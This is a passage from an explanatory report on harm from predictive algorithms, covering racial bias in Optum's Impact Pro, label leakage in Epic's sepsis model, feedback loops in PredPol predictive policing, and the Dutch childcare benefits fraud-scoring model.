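After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer. The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million commercially insured patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The first hospital was therefore probably not unusual. The developer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess to 7,758 conditions, a fall of 84%. They agreed to keep working, without payment, on a version for a future release.

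UnitedHealth welcomed the study as confirmation that its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", the Star Tribune reported. That was true, but it did not answer the criticism, because hospitals were using predicted cost to decide who needed care. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told the company to show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or to stop using it.

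UnitedHealth made a better argument in a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. It said the score was "just one of many data elements" for choosing patients and that the doctor's knowledge mattered most. Hospitals could use the product that way, but at the hospital in the study, the doctors' knowledge hardly changed the racial mix of the patients who enrolled.

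The blog Awesome Capital (November 2019) reposted a news article that said Optum had not commented on whether it would adopt the researchers' changes. Hospitals still widely use similar scores. EMARKETER's *Most US hospitals aren't testing their predictive AI models for bias*, which summarises a study published in 2025, lists identifying high-risk outpatients for follow-up among the most common uses of predictive models, at 79%. That figure doesn't show how many of the models still predict cost.

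More recent research supports the change of target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) introduced AEquity, a measure that compares how models learn from different groups' data. Among high-risk patients, AEquity showed a clear difference between Black and white patients when risk was defined by predicted costs, but no significant difference when it was defined by predicted chronic conditions. Differences remained among low-risk patients, so a better target may not solve every problem.

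### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs of sepsis are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model to warn hospital staff when a patient was likely to develop sepsis.

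The Epic Sepsis Model is a regression formula that converts information in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Epic built the model with data from three health organisations. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* puts the dataset at 405,000 patient encounters. By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using the model.

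That June, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. An external validation tests a model on patients from an institution whose data were not used to build it. The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

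The Michigan researchers measured the model's discrimination, its ability to separate patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, about the same as for COMPAS in Broward County.

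The hospital sent an alert when a score reached 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Fierce Healthcare reported that the model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Of the 6,971 stays it flagged, about 840 involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Even the correct alerts often came too late to be useful. The model flagged patients whom clinicians had not promptly given antibiotics in only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. That is one such patient for every 38 it flagged.

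Frequent false alarms also cause alert fatigue, in which staff start to ignore warnings, including the few that are right. This is the opposite of automation bias, which makes people trust a machine too much. A hospital that uses several systems can have both problems.

### Predictions that followed the clinicians

Singh blamed the gap between the two sets of results on how Epic had defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Epic had therefore trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

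The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could perform well in tests without giving anyone an early warning. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 10:00. The order raises the model's score, which triggers an alert at 10:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 11:00. In a test that counts every alert before 11:00, this would count as 45 minutes' warning, although the doctor was already treating the patient. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the outcome.

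Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much of the model's performance came from such cases. They used 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital and calculated the results three times, each time counting fewer of the later scores. They took orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

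| Scores counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model performed well or poorly depending on which scores the test counted. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. When the researchers counted only scores from before those orders, the model did no better than guessing.

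Leakage probably explains only part of the fall, because less information is available early in a stay and early sepsis is harder to recognise. To check this, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall from 0.62 to 0.47 for Epic's model. The study covers much of the same period as the 2021 validation, so the two are not independent evidence about how the model performs elsewhere.

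*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across published validations of the original model. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters in nine hospitals that looked for the cause of this variation. Sepsis models tend to do worse in hospitals where patients have more complicated illnesses and sepsis is more common.

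### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic objected in 2021 that the Michigan researchers had ignored the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It said their threshold suited a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, and that a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. This is correct, but a higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of cases, and it could not have improved the AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds.

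The company also said the formula was not secret, because customers could see it on their own systems. This gave hospitals more access than defendants scored by COMPAS had. Researchers outside those hospitals could not see the formula, and the performance figures were on a website for customers.

After the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the same model in different ways and published evidence that it helped patients. Epic promoted a randomised trial of sepsis warnings in an emergency department, by MetroHealth and Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* presents the trial's results as evidence that the warnings improved care. Kamran and colleagues cite another study, in which the model did not lead to faster antibiotic treatment.

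Sepsis alerts in general may well save lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced an alert system. This is stronger evidence for sepsis alerts as a whole than for Epic's original formula, because an alert can help through the routine a hospital builds around it, even when the model behind it is mediocre.

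Epic released a second version in 2022. It had begun work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new version combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own patients. It identifies sepsis using Sepsis-3, an international definition based on signs of infection and organ damage, instead of billing codes. Epic said Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. The definition dates from 2016, two years before the first model's release.

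The new version is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The old model ran silently in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so the fault that Kamran and colleagues found had largely gone.

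False alarms were still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new model flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin in the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for the same patient, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the alerts more accurate.

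The model also needs a blood count to score patients reliably in their first hour, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, with the highest share at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining cases there means catching only about 42% of all cases. The threshold needed to catch 60% also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

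Sepsis-3 is still an imperfect target. In the validation, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so untreated cases did not count as misses. The definition may also mark the start of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians who read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

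In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The 2026 study did not examine whether either version reduced deaths.

### Different faults need different tests

Impact Pro predicted its target well, but the target was the wrong one. The original Epic model predicted sepsis poorly, and the billing codes it used to define sepsis were a poor stand-in for the illness. The two products needed different repairs. Impact Pro's developer could remove most of the measured bias by changing the target while keeping the same inputs and method. Epic had to change its definition of sepsis, its type of model and the way hospitals trained it.

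Finding these faults also requires different tests. A hospital that checked Impact Pro's predictions against its own patients' bills would have found them accurate for both races. To find the bias, it would have had to compare the scores with a separate measure of illness. Testing the sepsis model on the hospital's own patients could reveal its weakness, but only if the test excluded scores produced after clinicians had acted.

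Many hospitals do no such checks. MedTech Dive reported on a study of the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, which found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients. Only 44% had tested them for bias, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their health records in 2024, up from 66% the year before.

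## Predictive policing and the feedback loop in arrest data

Predictive policing uses statistical forecasts to decide where officers patrol or whom they watch. The software learns from the crimes police know about and then influences where they look for more. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar weakness, because it partly predicted what doctors had already noticed. The best-known predictive policing product, PredPol, forecast where crimes would occur. It grew out of research by the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) and the University of California, Los Angeles, and the company that sold it renamed itself Geolitica in 2021.

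Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the method. The software divides a city into squares 150 metres wide, about the size of a city block, and estimates the current rate of crime in each one:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate, estimated from the past 365 days. The sum adds an amount for each earlier crime in the square, where tᵢ is the time of that crime, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. The formula comes from seismology, where it describes aftershocks.

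Suppose a square averages 0.02 burglaries a day, or about seven a year, with θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.2. A burglary yesterday adds 0.016 to today's rate, an increase of about 80%. A burglary ten days ago adds less than 0.003. The software ranks all the squares, and in Los Angeles each police division received a map of the top 20 for every shift. Officers were supposed to spend their spare time on shift in those squares.

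PredPol used only the type, place and time of recorded crimes, but police records can reflect unequal policing. The company said that leaving out race and other demographic data "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations". Impact Pro also ignored race, yet it put Black patients at a disadvantage because its target reflected unequal access to care.

### Drug crime in Oakland

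Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this with drug crime in Oakland, California. To measure drug crime without police data, they combined a national health survey on drug use with a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics. The survey implied that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city and varied mainly with population density. But police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, which are largely poor and non-white, as in other areas.

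The researchers then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in each group. The disparity arose because the software reproduced the pattern of past policing. There was no feedback loop in this first test, since patrols had no effect on the records.

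In a second test, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the number of crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and fed the extra crimes back into it. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already chosen. The 20% was an assumption, so the test shows how the algorithm would respond to extra recorded crimes, but not how many, if any, real patrols would add.

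Critics also objected that people don't always use drugs where they live. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. This defence is weaker for the incidents that involved dealing, which is less likely to happen near the dealer's home. Still, such differences probably can't explain all of a 200-fold gap.

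### An urn with two colours

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) explains the loop with a simple mathematical model of one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls.

1. The urn starts with red balls for district A and black balls for district B, based on the crimes already on record.
2. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour.
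3. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Otherwise nothing changes.

The mix of colours is the system's estimate of where crime occurs, and it also determines which district the officer visits each day. The officer learns nothing about the other district that day.

Even when the two districts have the same crime rate, the estimate does not move towards an even split as it should. An urn that starts with 60 red and 40 black balls settles at a share of red that is usually between 50% and 70%, and more data never corrects it. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely, so a few chance discoveries at the start can decide the outcome.

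Now suppose that a patrol finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues use the standard that police should be deployed in proportion to crime, so B should get 52.4% of patrols. When the urn starts out half black, 52.4% of new balls are black, which matches that share. But once the urn is 52.4% black, B gets 52.4% of patrols, and 54.8% of new balls are black. When the urn is 90% black, 90.8% of new balls are. The black share is always higher among new balls than among those already in the urn, and Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

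"Eventually" can be a very long time. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, B's share will be only about 61% after the officer has found 10,000 crimes, which at these rates would take more than 250 years. Over any realistic period, the starting records and luck matter more than a difference of one percentage point.

The feedback loop is much faster when crimes are more frequent and the system stops using old data, as PredPol did. Ensign and colleagues used an urn model to simulate two Oakland districts with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. To represent the loss of old data, they gave every ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Based on the crime rates, the higher-crime district should have received 56.7% of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share moved towards 100%.

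If one district has more crime than the other, a police chief might reject proportional deployment because an officer who always goes there will find the most crime. When the crime rates are equal, however, favouring one district uncovers no more crime but still subjects its residents to heavier policing.

### How much residents' reports help

PredPol also learned from crimes that residents reported, which can enter the records even when no officer is nearby. To include them, let d be the rate at which patrols discover crimes in a district, r the rate at which residents report them, and w_d and w_r the weights given to the two kinds of record, which add up to 1. The urn settles when the share of red among new balls equals the share already there. District A's long-run share, x, then satisfies:

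w_d(d_B − d_A)x² − [w_d(d_B − d_A) + w_r(r_A + r_B)]x + w_r r_A = 0

The table gives the resulting share of patrols for B, assuming that both discoveries and reports match the true crime rates.

| Weight on residents' reports | B's share when crime rates are 10% and 11% | B's share when crime rates are 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 53.6% | 73.2% |
| 10% | 62.4% | 91.1% |
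| 0% | 100% | 100% |

The top row is the correct split. Reports weaken the loop because both districts add them to the data every day, but they don't remove it because the patrolled district also adds its discoveries. With equal weights, the error is small when the districts are similar and larger when they differ, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

### Correcting for where police went

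Ensign and colleagues also found a way to remove the loop. Whenever the officer finds a crime, the researchers draw a second ball and record the crime only if the two balls have different colours. The more often police visit a district, the less likely each crime found there is to be recorded.

Suppose the urn is 90% red. Over 1,000 days the officer visits A about 900 times and finds 90 crimes, and visits B about 100 times and finds 11. In the raw records, A appears to have about eight times as much crime as B. The second draw keeps 10% of the discoveries in A and 90% of those in B, or 9 and 9.9 on average, which matches the true 10-to-11 ratio of the crime rates. The method discards about four-fifths of the discoveries in this example, but survey statisticians get a similar result by giving less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

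When the researchers filtered PredPol's inputs in this way, its simulated forecasts fluctuated around the correct split. Crimes reported by residents don't need this filter, so to apply it a police force would have to record which crimes its officers discovered and where they patrolled. The correction also assumes that officers visiting either district are equally likely to detect a given crime. If they search people more aggressively in one district, that district's crime rate will still look too high.

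The same problem can arise wherever a system's decisions determine what data it receives. Employers see job performance only for the people they hired, and recommender systems learn from clicks on the items they showed. Lum and Isaac give the example of Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu outbreaks from web searches and predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Many people blamed Google's search suggestions, which had begun to offer flu-related queries to users who did not have flu.

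### Older methods have the same problem

Long before PredPol, police used maps of past crimes to concentrate patrols in high-crime areas, a practice called hot-spot policing. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods by simulating 300 days in Baltimore, starting in January 2019. The simulations covered eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported any crimes.

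PredPol's patrols detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight settings. In five, they also had the smallest gap between the average police shares of Black and white neighbourhoods. But they became more unequal across neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings, compared with six for maps of the past month's crimes and three for maps with a longer history.

When Semsar and colleagues used only data on aggravated assaults, PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. When they used all types of crime, patrols shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings, although Black neighbourhoods still had more police on average in most of the simulations. These results depend on the unrealistic assumptions that police records include every crime, that one reporting rate applies to the whole city and that patrols deter nobody.

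### The Los Angeles trials

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, objected that the Oakland study did not describe how police used the product. He told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that the company did not forecast drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively, and that it used reports of crimes such as robbery, assault and car theft instead. Oakland did not use PredPol at the time.

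This is a good objection to treating the Oakland figures as a record of what PredPol did, and the urn model partly supports it, since residents' reports weaken the loop. But *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation by The Markup and the news site Gizmodo, found four customers that had used PredPol to forecast drug crimes, against the company's advice. Residents' reports are also uneven. The Markup cites federal figures showing that victims reported only 40% of violent crimes in 2020, and that white victims were less likely to report them than Black or Latino victims.

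PredPol's developers, Mohler and colleagues, tested the software in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, they chose at random whether officers would receive the software's map or one drawn by a crime analyst. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know that there were two kinds. The researchers also compared the software's forecasts with analysts' forecasts in Kent, England, without giving either to officers. Across both places, the software correctly predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did.

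At average patrol times, crime fell by 7.4% with the software's maps and 3.5% with the analysts'. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler later acknowledged in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that these estimates were too imprecise to show that the software had reduced crime more than the analysts had. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

The 2018 paper tested for racial bias in arrests during the trials. The racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between days with and without the software's maps. Police made about twice as many arrests inside the marked squares on days with the software's maps, but those squares also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower with the software in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

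These results are evidence that the software did not make arrests more racially unequal than the analysts' maps did. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show that either kind of map was fair. The trials also could not have revealed a slow feedback loop. The method switched from day to day, but crimes from software days and analyst days went into the same records, so any distortion from the software's patrols could have affected later maps of both kinds.

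### Leaked predictions and a test of accuracy

The best evidence of where deployed software sent police is a set of 5.9 million PredPol predictions from an unsecured server linked from the LAPD's website. The Markup and Gizmodo analysed these predictions, which PredPol had sent to 38 law enforcement agencies between 2018 and 2021. The software was more likely to predict crime in neighbourhoods with fewer white residents, and it also made more predictions for poorer areas. It made 2,900 predictions in 29 months around one low-income housing complex in Elgin, Illinois, compared with 154 in a mostly white area four miles away.

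MacDonald replied that the predictions reflected reported crime and directed police to the people most likely to become victims. PredPol's founders had calculated in 2018 that the algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino residents in Indianapolis up to 400% more than white residents. They devised a version that spread predictions more evenly but matched later crime reports less well. The company did not adopt it, and MacDonald said it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

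That argument depends on accurate forecasts and helpful patrols. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 predictions from 2018 for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime in type, place and shift. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

These percentages make the software look worse than it was, because it made about 80 predictions a day in a city with few serious crimes. Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the types the software forecast, so even if each one had matched a different prediction, the success rate would have been 1.4%. A fairer measure is the share of crimes that the software anticipated, which was 34 of the 336, or 10%, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). That is still poor, and results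 from one small city may not apply to larger ones.

### How much of the loop has anyone observed?

A runaway loop can develop only if predictions change where officers go and the extra patrols add crimes to the software's data. Plainfield's police visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations and said even those visits were coincidences, so no loop could have developed there. In Elgin, a deputy police chief said officers went to the housing complex because of other police programmes. In records from 11 departments, arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day.

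Los Angeles used its forecasts more. The Los Angeles Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected LAPD Data-Driven Policing Strategies* counted 24,247 visits to PredPol squares in January 2019, but about 74% lasted less than a minute, which gave officers little time to discover crimes. By then the department was using PredPol only for car theft and theft from vehicles, crimes that victims are likely to report themselves.

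The inspector general could not determine whether the program reduced crime, because the patrol records were unreliable. For one area, one system recorded 3,877 hours of patrols in predicted squares in a year, while another recorded 901. The square with the most visits contained a police facility. The department could not have properly applied Ensign and colleagues' correction with these records.

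*Algorithmic Policing*, a working paper by Jabri (2023), provides better evidence that patrols change crime records. It covers a US jurisdiction of more than a million people that in November 2019 added burglary to the crimes PredPol forecast. The software kept calculating the old squares but stopped sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar squares with and without instructions to patrol.

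Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 squares, but they also appeared to increase recorded traffic incidents. If software is trained on serious crimes, successful patrols should lower its later forecasts for the same place, which weakens the feedback loop. Patrols should raise those forecasts if the software is trained on offences that officers find by stopping people.

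Jabri also found that the patrols widened racial gaps in arrests. Arrests of white people for serious violent crimes fell, without a comparable fall for Black people, and traffic arrests of Black people appeared to rise. This is evidence that a deployed system had unequal effects, so the reassuring results from Los Angeles may not apply elsewhere.

Researchers have observed unequal targeting, and Jabri found that patrols can change crime records. But none of these studies followed a deployed system long enough to show its patrols driving its forecasts progressively further from the true pattern of crime. That runaway process has appeared only in mathematical models and simulations.

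### What happened to PredPol

The LAPD stopped using PredPol in April 2020. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes police chief Michel Moore as saying the department needed the money for more central activities during the pandemic. The decision also followed the inspector general's review and protests by local campaigners. By late 2021, only 15 of the 38 agencies in The Markup's investigation were still customers, and two of those said they had stopped using the software.

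In 2023 Wired reported that Geolitica would close at the end of the year. SoundThinking, a police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a patrol-planning product called ResourceRouter. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's crime-prediction code, but it had bought HunchLab, a rival forecasting product, in 2018. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies predictive policing, told The Markup in 2021 that large companies would keep making such forecasts as part of broader police data systems but would stop calling them predictive policing. Semsar and colleagues say that Baltimore police have used predictive policing tools since about 2018 and that the city did not first evaluate the tools' likely long-term effects.

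## Fraud scoring in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

During the 2010s, the Dutch tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay years of childcare benefits. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The tax office had used a self-learning model to choose which claims to check, so the affair became a standard example of algorithmic harm. The model discriminated, but the worst harm came from how officials treated people after the model selected them.

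The benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it pays up to 96% of the cost for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. The tax office pays in advance, calculates the correct amount afterwards and reclaims any excess. Parents can therefore easily end up in debt without doing anything wrong, and fraudsters can collect money before anyone checks their claims. In 2013 the Dutch public learned that a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. The case added to existing political pressure for tougher action against fraud.

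### A model that learned from earlier checks

The tax office's benefits department introduced its risk classification model that year, for childcare and housing benefits. The state secretary for finance explained how it worked in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). Staff gave the model thousands of claims that officials had already judged correct or incorrect, along with a list of indicators such as income, existing benefit debts and the distance from home to the childcare provider. The model weighted each indicator by how well it separated correct claims from incorrect ones.

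Each month, before payments went out, the model gave every new or changed claim a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Officials reviewed as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for.

The model was self-learning in the sense that staff kept retraining it on newly reviewed claims. The model had selected many of these claims itself, which risked a feedback loop like those found in predictive policing. The department also reviewed some randomly chosen claims, which should have weakened the loop. Some correct claims were also marked "incorrect" in the training data, because officials sometimes cut a benefit when a parent had not sent documents or the tax office had failed to record them properly. A model trained on these claims would partly learn to predict who had trouble dealing with the tax office.

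### Dutch citizenship as a risk factor

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Lacking it raised the score, while people with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The state secretary said the indicator was included because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in staff's experience, foreign applicants made more mistakes.

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), found that the tax office's use of nationality in its risk model was unlawful and discriminatory. Nationality can matter to a claim, because foreigners must live in the Netherlands lawfully to get the benefit, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence and treated all foreigners as a higher risk. Documents prove that the model used the citizenship indicator from March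 2016 to October 2018, and the tax office said it had done so since 2013. In 2017, however, the tax office had told the authority that it did not use nationality to select claims for extra checks. The authority later fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

The government published the model's results in *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* in 2022. The table compares the childcare claimants the model selected with all claimants, using data from 2015 to 2019.

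| | Selected claimants | All claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's average annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Median time since receiving a citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |
| Average distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |

The government attributed part of this pattern to the larger benefits poorer families receive. That explanation is incomplete, because the model predicted whether a claim contained an error, not how much money was at stake.

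Removing citizenship from the model seems to have changed little. The indicator lost weight as the model was trained on more correct claims from foreigners, and staff dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer improved predictions. But in a sample month in 2019, 21% of the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare claimants still lacked Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5% of the others. Other indicators could identify much the same people, such as the age of a person's citizen service number, which the department had included to show how long they had been in the country. Impact Pro and PredPol likewise produced racial disparities without using race.

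### From a high score to a debt

When a claim had a high score, an official reviewed it and decided whether to reduce the benefit, without knowing the score or why the model had selected the claim. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that reviewers received only the claimant's citizen service number. This kept the score from influencing their decisions, but it also left them unable to tell parents what had looked wrong. Amnesty found that parents who asked which information was missing often got no answer. In 2021 the department tested a replacement on 500 housing claims. Reviewers in that test knew why a claim was being checked and told the claimant.

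Accounts differ on what happened to payments during a review. Amnesty International wrote that the tax office suspended them immediately. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, new claimants had to wait, sometimes for months, while existing claimants kept receiving their old amount without any increase they had requested. The ministry accepted that the wait could put new claimants in financial difficulty.

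Officials then asked many claimants for documents. The benefits agency later reviewed a sample of old files for *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), including 100 childcare cases in which officials had stopped the benefit after the model selected the claim. In 88 of them, the parent had received a request for documents but had not fully answered it. The law required officials to send a reminder before stopping the benefit, but they had done so in only 6 of the 88.

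The tax office also treated the right to the benefit as all or nothing. Parents could lose the entire benefit if a signature was missing from the childcare contract, or if they paid their own share of the bill late or incompletely. For example, a low-income mother with a childcare bill of €12,000 a year might receive a benefit of 96%, or €11,520, and pay only €380 of the remaining €480. If the tax office reduced her benefit in proportion to what the provider had received, she would have to repay €96. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have to repay the full €11,520. A high earner with the same bill would have received about €4,000, and so would have to repay much less for the same mistake.

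Officials could then label a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred the parent from repaying in instalments. Amnesty reports that officials applied this label by default to people already marked as fraudsters who owed more than €3,000. The model selected about 26,000 childcare claims, of which 3,085 (12%) led to the label.

Some families lost their homes because they could not pay the rent or mortgage. Others suffered unemployment, mental illness or divorce. The authorities also took children from some families into care.

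### The fall of the government

The government received warnings years before it acted. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax office's disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families, and official advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. The scandal became widely known in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the victims had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

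The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent the tax office had wrongly accused. By June 2021, about 42,000 parents had come forward, and 19,000 of them had received compensation.

The department stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. It abandoned the model for good in July 2020 because the model did not comply with privacy law.

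### How much harm did the model cause?

Amnesty International called the model a small but important and underreported part of the scandal. It said in *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines*, its FAQ on the report, that nobody knew how many people the model had harmed. It also noted that white Dutch parents were among the scandal's victims.

According to the agency's figures, the model selected more than 80,000 people across both benefits, and the government later recognised about 5,500 of them as victims of the scandal. By mid-2021, 19,000 parents had already received compensation, so the model selected at most roughly 29% of recognised victims. The true share must be lower, because the government has recognised more victims since then. Some of the 5,500 may have got into trouble through a different check.

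The agency's 2024 study also compared 1,200 files selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks, and found no sign that officials had treated the first group more harshly. For childcare, the comparison group was people selected because they received large benefits. Excluding files chosen because they belonged to known victims, 146 of 500 claimants selected by the model were later recognized as victims, as were 145 of 500 in the comparison group. However, officials marked 233 of 600 childcare claimants selected by the model for manual checks of all future changes, compared with 186 of 600 in the comparison group. The agency was investigating itself, though two outside professors reviewed the work. The comparison group for housing benefit turned out to be unsuitable.

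Selection can be unfair even if everyone selected is treated equally. Each check exposed a parent to the all-or-nothing rule, and the model directed checks towards single parents, people on low incomes and recent immigrants. The number of checks depended on how many reviewers were available, so without the model, officials would probably have checked about as many people and treated them just as harshly. The model therefore probably affected who was harmed more than how many people were harmed. Even a fair model would have left the recovery rule in place. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts using a fixed rule, without any prediction.

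The courts shared responsibility for the tax office's all-or-nothing reading of the law. The Raad van State, the highest court for benefit disputes, accepted that reading until October 2019.

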